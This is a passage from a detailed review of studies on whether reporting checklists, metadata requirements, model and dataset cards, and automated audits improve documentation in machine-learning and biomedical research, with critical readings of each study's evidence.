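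Reuel and colleagues plan to repeat their audit at regular intervals, which would at least show whether reporting is improving. They will need to separate changes in reporting from changes in their software. If Auto-BenchmarkCards processed another 107 benchmarks as fully as it has processed those for GPT-5, the median completeness score would rise from 10.7% to about 93%, even if no author had written anything new. A fair comparison would run the same version of the software on the benchmarks and results published in each period.

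## Conferences that made checklists and metadata compulsory

Computer scientists publish much of their research at conferences, where reporting requirements changed on known dates. The Hugging Face counts have no such date. Researchers can compare papers from before and after a change, or from conferences with different rules, but these comparisons are only natural experiments. Unlike in the medical trials of journal checklists, nobody chose at random which papers a rule would cover, and the rules often arrived together with other changes.

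Most of the rules apply to machine-learning papers in general, not just those that introduce benchmarks, but they cover many of the same details, such as metrics, error bars and the number of runs.

### NeurIPS 2019

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a compulsory reproducibility checklist in 2019. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions such as whether they had clearly defined their metrics and error bars. They filled it in when they submitted a paper and, if the conference accepted it, again with the final version. NeurIPS also expected, but did not require, researchers to release their code for accepted papers on new algorithms.

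*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) compared the share of NeurIPS papers with code to the shares at the previous year's NeurIPS and at ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not reported | Under 50% |
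| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose by at least 24 percentage points in a year, but the checklist may have had little to do with it. ICML reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging authors to share code, a year before it adopted a version of the checklist. The code policy, or a general trend towards sharing, could explain most of the rise at NeurIPS. The 2018 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because NeurIPS had already tried an earlier checklist on the final versions of that year's papers.

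In their checklist answers, authors said that error bars were not applicable for 36% of submissions and that they had described how they ran their experiments for 89%. For at least 25% of submissions, then, authors must have said both. A few may have had good reasons to leave out error bars, but many probably just reported scores without any measure of uncertainty.

Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. Reviewers reported in 5,298 reviews that the authors had provided code, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had helped. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of the papers.

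### The language-processing conferences of 2020 and 2021

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, introduced their own checklist in 2020. To submit a paper, authors had to report whether it included each item on the checklist, but they could answer "no" to every question and still have the paper considered. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences didn't publish them with the papers.

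Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. As a baseline, they used 50 papers that other researchers had checked by hand before the checklist existed. These papers came from the 2018 meeting of EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. Of the ten items that appeared in both datasets, eight had higher reporting rates in the accepted papers from 2020 and 2021, including items on computing costs, summary statistics and hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose before training a model).

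The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 2018 figures come from reading papers, while the later ones come from authors describing their own papers. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have supplied code. If "yes" answers on some other item were true equally often, a reported rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 50%, so overreporting alone could make the item appear to rise by 20 points. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also point out that the 2018 sample contained only papers with experiments, which report more experimental details, and this would make any increase look smaller. The sample also had only 50 papers, so for an item that half of them reported, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 points either way.

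Any improvement seems to have stopped quickly. Across the four conferences, which took place within about a year, answers to the same item differed by at most 6.6 points, except where changes to the form probably caused the difference. The share of submissions with a link to code did not grow, though a year is a short time in which to detect a trend. A one-off rise followed by a plateau would make sense if the form reminded authors to add details they already had, which took a few minutes and left only the more laborious items.

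Some authors clearly didn't engage with the form. In 848 submissions (8.2%), every item had the same response. Of these, 664 had "yes" throughout and 89 were left entirely blank, which only one conference allowed. Some of the all-"yes" papers may really have included everything. Acceptance rates otherwise tended to rise with the number of "yes" answers, but all-"yes" papers had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below their conference's average. Reviewers therefore seem to have judged the papers by their contents rather than by the form.

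Conferences also accepted papers whose authors admitted to serious omissions. About 44.5% of submissions presented new data, which makes them the closest group here to benchmark papers. In nearly one in 11 of these, the authors said they had neither described how they collected the data nor provided a way to download it. Conferences still accepted 28.9% of this group, compared with 39.4% of all submissions. Enforcement requires reviewers to act on a "no", and here they often didn't. In 19.6% of submissions without code, the authors said they had not explained their metrics. Without code or an explanation, a reader may have no way to find out how the authors calculated a score.

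Reviewers were more positive about this checklist than those at NeurIPS had been. At the two conferences that asked them, 17.0% called it very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful. But the NeurIPS survey also let reviewers say they hadn't read the answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Publishing the answers at EMNLP 2025

Magnusson and colleagues recommended that conferences publish the completed checklists, so that authors would feel more accountable for what they wrote. EMNLP did this in 2025 for all accepted papers in its main track and in Findings, a second tier for papers with narrower contributions. By then the NLP conferences had a longer checklist, with 23 questions on ethics and social impact as well as reproducibility. Authors must cite the relevant section of the paper for each "yes" and explain each "no".

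Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to be inadequate. They also found at least one logical contradiction in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%, although the abstract gives 6%). For example, some authors said they had not used or created any data, code or models, but then said they had documented them. Around 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks of their work.

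These figures probably overstate how careless authors were. Jinnath and Zhao judged explanations by word count and treated anything up to about ten words as inadequate. "The artifacts are used with their original license" would count as inadequate, although it is one of their own examples of an explanation. Authors left the explanation empty in 213 of 2,074 cases, or about 10%, which is a safer estimate of outright neglect. Many of the contradictions may be slips that better software would prevent. Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the form's detailed questions once an author answers "no" to the general one.

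Authors answered the technical questions more carefully than the ethical ones. The section on computational experiments, which covers settings, error bars and software versions, had one of the highest rates of "yes" answers and the lowest rate of inadequate explanations. This is encouraging for evaluation reports, because the details they leave out are mostly technical.

The study can't show whether publication made authors more careful, because the earlier, private answers were to a different form and the conference didn't keep a group of checklists private for comparison. It does show that some authors submitted empty or contradictory entries despite publication. Jinnath and Zhao didn't systematically test whether the sections cited for "yes" answers contained the promised information, but they found some papers that cited their limitations section for potential risks when that section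 discussed only technical shortcomings.

### The NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. It at first encouraged but did not strictly require authors to attach documentation based on a published framework such as datasheets, and most complied. Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot (2024), in *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers*, found that 90.95% of the track's 232 dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 had documentation attached. They used a language model to search for specific kinds of information in these papers and their attachments, and in 4,041 papers from *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, two journals that publish descriptions of datasets from all the sciences.

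| Information stated | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalisation, including unsuitable uses | 65.08% | 8.14% |
| How the authors will maintain the dataset | 53.88% | 0.42% |
| Who collected the data | 2.59% | 3.91% |
| Who labelled the data (labelled datasets only) | 2.20% | 3.56% |

The first two gaps are very large, but the track's requirements don't fully explain them. The journals' most common topics include gene sequencing, medical imaging and chemistry. A chemist who publishes solubility measurements may not expect anyone to train a model on them, so may see no reason to discuss how well such a model would generalise. Machine-learning researchers think about this problem constantly. The kinds of data also differ, since 98.28% of the NeurIPS papers involved labelling, compared with only 42.28% of the journal papers.

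In addition, a team that disliked writing documentation could submit its dataset to another conference, so the track may have attracted teams that would have documented their data anyway. The periods also differ. The journal papers go back to 2015, and the share of them stating limits on generalisation rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.35% in 2022. Even in a recent year, the journals were far behind the NeurIPS track.

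The two journals also differ from each other, though both cover many sciences. Limits on generalisation appear in 12.37% of papers in *Scientific Data* but only 0.68% in *Data in Brief*. This 18-fold gap is larger than the eightfold gap between the NeurIPS track and the journals combined. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues attribute much of the variation to submission guidelines, because items that the journals explicitly request, such as recommended uses, appear in almost every paper. That is plausible, but journals may also tend to request what authors already like to write about.

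The last two rows of the table are harder to explain by either field or self-selection. Documentation frameworks include questions about who collected and labelled the data, and nine in ten of the NeurIPS papers came with documentation, yet almost none described these people in any detail. If conscientious teams had documented everything, these rows should have shown a gap as well. Authors seem to answer the questions they find natural or easy and skip others on the same form.

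### Machine-readable metadata in 2025

For 2025 the track required new datasets to come with metadata in Croissant, a machine-readable format. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, its columns and their data types, and details such as the licence. Programs can then find and load the dataset without custom code.

In *Croissant Baker*, Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2026) tried to retrieve a Croissant file for each of the 497 papers that the track accepted that year and succeeded for 426 (85.7%).

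| Where the authors put the dataset | Papers | With retrievable metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 321 | 319 |
| Kaggle, a site for datasets and data-science competitions | 36 | 36 |
| Other hosts and registries | 68 | 68 |
| No public address given | 72 | 3 |

Whether a paper had metadata depended almost entirely on whether it gave a public address for its dataset. Of the 425 papers that gave one, 423 had metadata. The other 72 often present a method, a software framework or a procedure for testing models, so some of them may have had no dataset to describe. This probably also explains why only six of the 16 papers on reinforcement learning had metadata, since that field often tests models in simulated environments, which aren't collections of files.

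Many authors could meet the requirement without writing any of the Croissant file, because Hugging Face and Kaggle generate it automatically once someone uploads a dataset. The compliance rate of over 99%, which would be extraordinary for a form filled in by hand, is therefore a success for automation. The rule may also have persuaded some authors to choose a host that produces the files, but the rate isn't evidence that authors thought harder about their data. Al Attrach and colleagues also give no figure for the previous year, when many of the same hosts would presumably have produced the same files.

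Automatically generated metadata files can be nearly empty. Al Attrach and colleagues uploaded seven medical and scientific datasets to Hugging Face, and for five of them the generated metadata contained no description of the tables or columns. Kaggle did better on most tables but labelled some numerical identifiers as text. The researchers had built a rival tool and chose the test cases, which included some unusual file formats, so automatic metadata is probably better for ordinary datasets.

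Even a complete Croissant file leaves out most of what a benchmark user needs to know. The core format describes the structure of the data but not how its creators collected it or whom it represents, and Al Attrach and colleagues say datasheets are still necessary for that. An extension adds optional fields for intended uses and limitations, but a person has to fill them in. The files also don't record the prompt, answer limit or scoring rule later used to test a model.

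### Checking the answers against the paper

A completed checklist is useful only if the answers are true. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) selected 119 checklist items that authors had answered "yes" in 15 NeurIPS 2022 papers. They checked the answers by hand against the papers and agreed with 103 of them (86.6%).

This is better than the 71.5% of code claims that reviewers confirmed in 2019. Claims about code may be unusually unreliable because some authors answer "yes" when they intend to release the code later, and reviewers may overlook a link. But 15 papers is a small sample, and Liu and Shah compared the answers only with the text. An author who truthfully said the paper reported error bars would pass even if the error bars were wrong.

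Reading every paper this closely would take reviewers too long, so Liu and Shah gave the same questions to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. It was right on 86.6% of the items, by coincidence the same share as the authors. It disagreed with 75% of the authors' incorrect answers, or about 12 of the 16. Four of its own 16 mistakes were incorrect answers that it missed, so it must have wrongly disputed about 12 correct ones, and about half of its warnings would have been false alarms. Half of its mistakes came from questions that the text alone couldn't settle, for example because the information was in a figure.

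NeurIPS tested a similar tool in 2024, this time to help authors before they submitted their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports on 234 voluntary submissions to an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant compared each checklist answer and its written justification with the paper and suggested improvements, and only the authors saw the results.

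The assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every submission. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using it, about 70% found it useful and about 70% said they would make changes. Among the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate feedback and 14 mentioned excessive strictness.

Authors seem to have mostly changed their checklists, not their research. In 40 cases they submitted the same paper to the assistant a second time. They rewrote at least one justification in 39 of these cases and changed a "yes", "no" or "not applicable" answer in 22. Over half of the rewritten justifications more than doubled in length. In the survey, 14 authors said they planned to improve their justifications, while only six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources. This gives limited support to the reflection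 mechanism, because a few authors did find something missing from their papers. However, Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group, and their volunteers were probably more conscientious than most authors.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They gave a second language model three attempts to rewrite the justifications for better scores, leaving the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, and the assistant gave full marks to one that described hardware mentioned nowhere in the paper and another that included an invented web address for the code.

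GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. They could also write more convincing false justifications. A checker that follows links and opens the code would be harder to fool than one that reads only what the author wrote.

### Running the authors' code

The STAI-X conference used such a checker in 2026. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how an AI agent inspected and, where feasible, ran the code for 36 accepted papers before publication. Each paper's authors first filled in a row for each table and figure of experimental results, giving the command that should reproduce it, the expected output, how far the numbers might vary, and whether readers could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. The agent then compared the code and its output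 with the paper. If it found a problem that the authors could reasonably fix, it drafted a request, which a human reviewer had to approve. The conference wouldn't publish a paper until its authors had dealt with every request.

The agent checked 133 results; 48 checks succeeded and 85 failed. Of the failed checks, 68 were judged to need no action from the authors. A check may fail because the data is private, for instance, or because a full run costs more than the conference can afford. Three of the successful checks still led to requests. After human review, the organisers sent 20 requests about ten papers, covering problems such as missing code, programs that crashed, and differences between the code and the paper. The authors responded with corrections, extra materials or explanations, and reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests.

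Of the conference schemes, STAI-X's has the most direct evidence that a compulsory procedure led authors to fix faults in their work. More than a quarter of the papers had a problem that human reviewers thought worth raising, and the authors had a strong reason to respond. But closing a request didn't always mean anyone had reproduced the result, and some results remained unverified. The conference was also small and had no comparison group, so some authors might have found the problems themselves.

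The authors' statements also influenced the audit. When Dong and colleagues repeated the audit for the ten papers with blank checklists, the agent made different choices about which code to examine and whether to request changes. The statements prevent pointless requests, such as asking for private patient data, but an author could probably avoid some requests by promising less. A conference could limit this by publishing the statements, so that readers can see which results the authors described as only partly reproducible.

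Automated checks can also produce false accusations. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of a similar project at ICML 2026 withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong. The organisers had found that the reproduction compared running times in different units.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that none of these measures deals with dishonest authors. Someone who invents results can answer "yes" to every question, so a checklist verifies, in the paper's words, "intention, not execution". Running the code afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because working code shows only that an author could have obtained the published numbers. The author may have reported a more favourable run.

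They also cite a natural experiment from computer security. A study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences found that 40% came with code or other materials, and that 44% of those materials worked. During the decade studied, the conferences introduced committees to check submitted materials, but neither percentage improved by a statistically significant amount. Authors could usually decline the check without penalty, and it often happened after acceptance. STAI-X also checked papers after acceptance, but it could still withhold publication.

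Keita and Homan propose that conferences require a signed record of each experiment. A program would monitor the experiment and record the scores, the hardware activity, and digital fingerprints of the code and settings. An independent service would sign the record with a key that the author doesn't have, so anyone could detect later changes. The service would also log failed and abandoned runs, which would make it harder to run an experiment ten times and report only the best score. But authors could still do their trial runs without the monitor and switch it on only for the last one.

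For evaluations, the record of abandoned runs may be the most useful part, since ordinary reports rarely include them. The hardware readings would help less when an evaluator tests a model on another company's servers, because the evaluator's own computer does little of the computation. A signature also can't reveal an honest mistake, such as the faulty stop instruction in RedSage-Bench.

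## Studies of people who write and read documentation

The conference studies examine what authors submitted, so they give only indirect evidence of what a form made authors do. A few researchers have instead watched or interviewed people as they used documentation. Most of these studies involved fewer than 30 people and dealt with models or datasets, not benchmarks. The studies measured downloads, what documents contained, which problems engineers noticed, and people's opinions.

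### Adding cards to popular models

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 models on Hugging Face. All were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded models and previously had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. For comparison, the researchers chose 92 similar models at random and left their cards unchanged.

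Their difference-in-differences analysis compares the two groups' changes in downloads from the three weeks before the new cards to the three weeks after. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a holiday. The method assumes that without the new cards, downloads in both groups would have followed the same trend.

| Batch | Models given cards | Change in their weekly downloads (95% interval) | Change in comparison group |
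|---|---|---|---|
| First, week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second, week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The cards had no clear effect in the first batch and apparently a large one in the second. The two intervals for models with new cards don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday, on 24 November, also fell in the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison group should have adjusted for most of its effect. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, but weighting the batches by the precision of their estimates reduces it to about 3%.

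Downloads measure use, not the quality of an evaluation. The models were already finished, so writing the cards couldn't have changed how anyone built or tested them. At most, the second batch shows that some users respond to a card. For the selection mechanism to work, users must also turn away from whatever the documentation reveals to be weak. Users who just prefer models with long cards would choose good and bad models alike.

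### A tool that prompts authors

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, looked for model cards outside Hugging Face and found only 24 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and 28 from companies. Hugging Face shows every model's description under the label "Model Card", but the 50 descriptions they sampled there covered about as much as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias.

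Bhat and colleagues concluded that authors need encouragement while they are still developing a model, so they built DocML, a tool that works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists keep code, results and notes in one notebook. DocML lists the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one when the author points to it, and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the relevant code and warns about empty sections before the author exports the card.

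The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had all shared at least one model before. All 16 learned about model cards, and eight, chosen at random, used DocML. Each person received a notebook with a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places, which the researchers didn't point out. Participants then did two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose between two models and improved the card. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card.

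| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who wrote about ethical considerations | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |
| People who kept the card and notebook consistent in the first task | 6 | 2 |

The first row is weak evidence. If DocML had no effect, a split as uneven as three to none would occur about one time in five. A technical fault also kept one of the three from getting the tool until the end of the second task. The last row mostly reflects the tool's design. DocML stores the card inside the notebook, so authors have only one copy to update.

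The middle row comes closest to measuring quality, and it shows no benefit from DocML. Both groups missed more than half of the planted errors. DocML prompted people to consider more topics, but it apparently didn't make them check the existing entries more carefully.

DocML may even have drawn attention away from evaluation. People without the tool mostly added details about metrics, test data and test procedures, while those with it tended to add fewer new sections but wrote more about ethics and the model's purpose. Six of the eight people with the tool had read its explanations of the sections, particularly those on fairness and caveats. A template may therefore lead authors to spend more of their limited time on the topics it lists and less on others.

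These results give some support to the reflection mechanism, at least for what authors write about. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test a reminder, because both groups had just heard about model cards. DocML might help more in ordinary work, where people forget about them. The study compared the participants' documents and working habits, but not the quality of the models.

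### What engineers notice with a datasheet

Documentation may also prompt its readers to reflect. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. The 23 participants, mostly working engineers and students, received 171 photographs of faces and a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and detect suspicious behaviour. About 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people, so a system trained on them would probably be less accurate for women and for people who are not white.

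Eleven of the participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while planning how to respond to the request. Boyd then interviewed them and asked about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without a datasheet (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
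| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The engineer who never raised an issue hadn't read the datasheet. Of the seven who raised one while working, four were reading the datasheet at the time. One of these four reached a passage about consent and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" The three who weren't reading it were looking at the photographs or the shop's request, so the datasheet may not have prompted them.

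The sample is too small for us to be confident that the datasheet helped. A gap at least as large as seven in 11 against four in 12 would occur by chance about one time in five. A study would need roughly 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups may have been unusually alert to questions of race and policing.

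All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually raised an issue, but five did so only when Boyd asked directly. Those five apparently knew about such problems but weren't thinking about them. A single direct question might therefore achieve much of what a long datasheet does, although people asked for a problem will usually find one to mention. An evaluation form could include the question "What might make this score misleading?" as well as fields for the settings.

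Boyd wrote the datasheet for the experiment and stated in it that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them may not have consented. An author who wants others to use a dataset may be less candid. The experiment also ended before anyone built a system, so it can't show whether the engineers would have fixed the problems they noticed.

### Opinions about benchmark cards

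Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who had evaluated models, including six doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, about documentation for benchmarks. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, the participants described how they chose benchmarks and what made choosing difficult, then looked at a sample BenchmarkCard and discussed whether it would have helped. The researchers didn't test how documentation affected the participants' choices.

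Most said it would, and they particularly liked the sections on methods, validation and risks. More than half independently asked for sample questions from the benchmark and a direct comparison with similar ones. The 30-field template has no field for sample questions, even though one can quickly show a reader whether a test of "reasoning" contains arithmetic or legal argument.

One participant said the overview and data description would be enough to decide whether a benchmark was useful. If many readers stop there, a serious limitation further down the card will have little influence on their choice of benchmark. Sokol and colleagues could have tested this by asking people to choose between a sound benchmark and a flawed one, giving cards to only half of the people. They conclude that the cards support better decisions, but they measured only whether people expected the cards to help.

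They also surveyed benchmark authors about cards that a language model, GPT-4o mini, had drafted from their papers. Of the 25 who replied, ten said their card was correct or needed only minor clarification. Suggested corrections included the dataset's size, the origin of the questions and how people had labelled them. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the replies support asking authors to check automatic drafts. Almost all the authors approved of standard documentation for benchmarks, though those who dislike documentation may have been less likely to answer the survey.

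Readers may judge a document partly by how complete it looks. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, an analysis of dataset cards on Hugging Face, reports that comprehensive content about the dataset strongly influenced how people rated a card's overall quality. This is a reasonable way to judge a card, but a reader could easily take a thorough card as a sign that the dataset itself is good.

### Why practitioners skip or shorten documentation

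Interviews with the people who have to write documentation help explain why so much of it is thin. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company in the summer of 2020. They then asked each person to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had recently used, and interviewed them again afterwards. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write *Datasheets for Datasets*, so the team had no obvious reason to look for faults in it.

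The practitioners thought documentation was useful, but they kept information about their data in wikis, slides, emails and code. Several considered the code the best record because separate documents go out of date.

One team started writing its own short datasheets after developing a model with data of undocumented origin. A member called the data "useless just because there was no documentation on it". The team's own trouble with missing information gave it a reason to write documentation, one that most authors lack.

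When answering the 51 questions, the practitioners were often unsure how much detail to give and what a stranger would need to know. When they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask colleagues. They cared more about whether the company had approved a dataset for use than about whether anyone should use it. They also failed to connect the questions with the harms the questions were meant to bring to mind.

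This is evidence against the strongest version of the reflection mechanism, in which answering good questions is enough to make authors think. Boyd's engineers had a datasheet that explicitly described two problems, while these practitioners had to work out the implications of their own answers. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts, with guidance on how features of a dataset can cause harm and what to do about it. The equivalent on an evaluation form would be a warning beside the token limit that answers may be cut off.

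Heger and colleagues caution that they didn't test datasheets as the format's designers intended them to be used. Participants received one 15-page document that wasn't adapted to their work, and no advice about when to answer each question. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrived continuously, although datasheets were designed for fixed datasets. Only two were preparing a dataset for people outside the company, as benchmark authors usually do.

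The amount of work is another obstacle. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that proposed documentation formats, and classed 78% of the formats as manual and only 7% as needing little or no human effort. It attributes practitioners' reluctance to document partly to how tedious it is to gather the information, citing *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022), which draws on interviews with 24 practitioners. These studies mostly predate AI agents that can search a team's files and draft the documentation, so gathering the information is probably less tedious now.

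Participants in the study by Heger and colleagues wanted software to do as much of the documentation work as possible. The researchers deliberately did not fully adopt this as a design requirement, because it conflicts with the aim of making people reflect.

### What technical and policy readers want

Reuel and colleagues conducted the most recent interviews, between February and April 2026, while developing Evaluation Cards. The paper lists 12 interviewees, although parts of it give the number of interviews as ten. Seven did technical work, such as testing models at companies. The other five worked in policy, and three of those also had technical roles. The researchers asked what decisions people made with evaluation results, what information was usually missing, and whether they ever had to evaluate an evaluation. Participants also tried the Evaluation Cards website.

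The interviewees' recurring concerns became the four signals on each Evaluation Card. Nearly all the technical interviewees and most of the policy interviewees raised reproducibility, and both groups raised comparability. Provenance and completeness were mainly policy concerns, and all five policy interviewees asked about provenance.

Several technical interviewees asked for more detail about methods and scoring, while interviewees in policy said policymakers need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical information. The website therefore has separate research and summary views.

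A summary saves time but can make it harder to judge how serious a gap is. A policymaker who reads that nobody documented the prompt can't tell whether a different prompt would have moved the score by one point or by 50. Someone with technical knowledge still has to judge that, perhaps on the policymaker's behalf.

Two policy interviewees praised the website, one for saving time and the other for being better than the alternatives. But Reuel and colleagues had recruited people through their own networks, and participants were giving their opinions to the team that made the website. Interviewees also said they wanted to see what was missing, but the researchers didn't measure whether seeing that something was missing made them trust a score less.

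### Whether documentation changes the evaluation itself

None of these studies measured whether documentation changed how anyone designed an evaluation. The closest evidence comes from the NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant, but it concerned what authors would report rather than how they would test a model.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the DocML experiment to plant a fault in an evaluation instead of in its documentation. For example, they could give engineers a working harness with the 256-token limit from Verma's GSM8K test. One group would report a score without a form, a second would fill in a form asking for the token limit, and a third would also have to state the share of answers that the limit cut off. The researchers would count how many people in each group raised the limit before reporting a score. If the third group raised it more often than the first but the second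 group did not, this would suggest that a form prompts reflection only when it asks people to measure the consequences of a setting.

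## Trials of reporting checklists in medicine and biology

Researchers in medicine and biology have tested reporting checklists on a much larger scale than anyone has in AI, sometimes by randomly assigning papers to a checklist. Their results are relevant to AI because its reporting standards often follow medical examples. Bender and Friedman modeled data statements partly on medical reporting, and the forms that AI conferences require look much like those of medical journals.

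Most of this research concerns two checklists. CONSORT, first published in 1996, covers reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. ARRIVE, from 2010, covers experiments on live animals. Both list information that reports should include so that readers can judge whether a result could be biased, such as whether the study used blinding, which means keeping the people who measure the outcome from knowing which patients or animals received the treatment.

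### Recommending a checklist

Journals usually support a checklist by recommending it in their instructions to authors. More than 600 biomedical journals had endorsed CONSORT by about 2015, according to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*. Some of these endorsements are weak. All the leading kidney journals mention CONSORT in their instructions. But *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* reviewed trials in one disease and found only three trials that mentioned following CONSORT and one that included the completed checklist.

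Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane review of journals' endorsement of CONSORT. Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, the review concluded that endorsement may improve reporting but that reporting remained inadequate. A later review covered nine other guidelines. Wang and colleagues call its results inconclusive, whereas Blanco, Altman and colleagues (2019), in *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines*, say it showed no improvement.

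The effect of a journal's policy is hard to separate from other differences between journals. *Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* reports that in the 1990s, trial reports improved more at the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, which had adopted CONSORT, than at *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which had not. But because the comparison group was a single journal, anything peculiar to that journal could explain the gap.

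*ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) found no benefit from journals' support for the ARRIVE guidelines. It scored 236 papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia from 2009 and 2015, before and after the guidelines came out. In five journals that supported ARRIVE, the average share of items that papers fully reported rose from 55.3% to 60.5%. In two journals that didn't, it rose from 51.8% to 60.2%. Without the second group, readers might have attributed the five-point rise in the supporting journals to the guidelines.

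### Asking every author to fill it in

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested a stronger policy at *PLOS ONE*, a very large online journal. The trial, IICARus, included 1,689 manuscripts on live-animal research submitted between March and June 2015. For 845 chosen at random, the journal told authors they had to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page on which each item appeared, before the paper could advance. It handled the other 844 as usual.

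If authors did not submit the required checklist, the journal asked once more and then let the paper proceed without it. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. The authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know that a trial was under way.

*PLOS ONE* accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the ordinary group and 332 from the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, which doesn't match the sum of the two groups.) Two trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper belonged to, scored each one against ARRIVE's 38 subitems, and a third resolved their disagreements.

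No paper in either group reported everything. The median paper reported 36.8% of the relevant subitems in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group, a difference equivalent to one subitem in 38. The only subitem with a statistically significant improvement was the description of the animals' living conditions, such as lighting, temperature and food, which appeared in 52.1% of papers in the ordinary group and 74.1% in the checklist group. Laboratories usually have these details to hand, so authors can add them in a few minutes.

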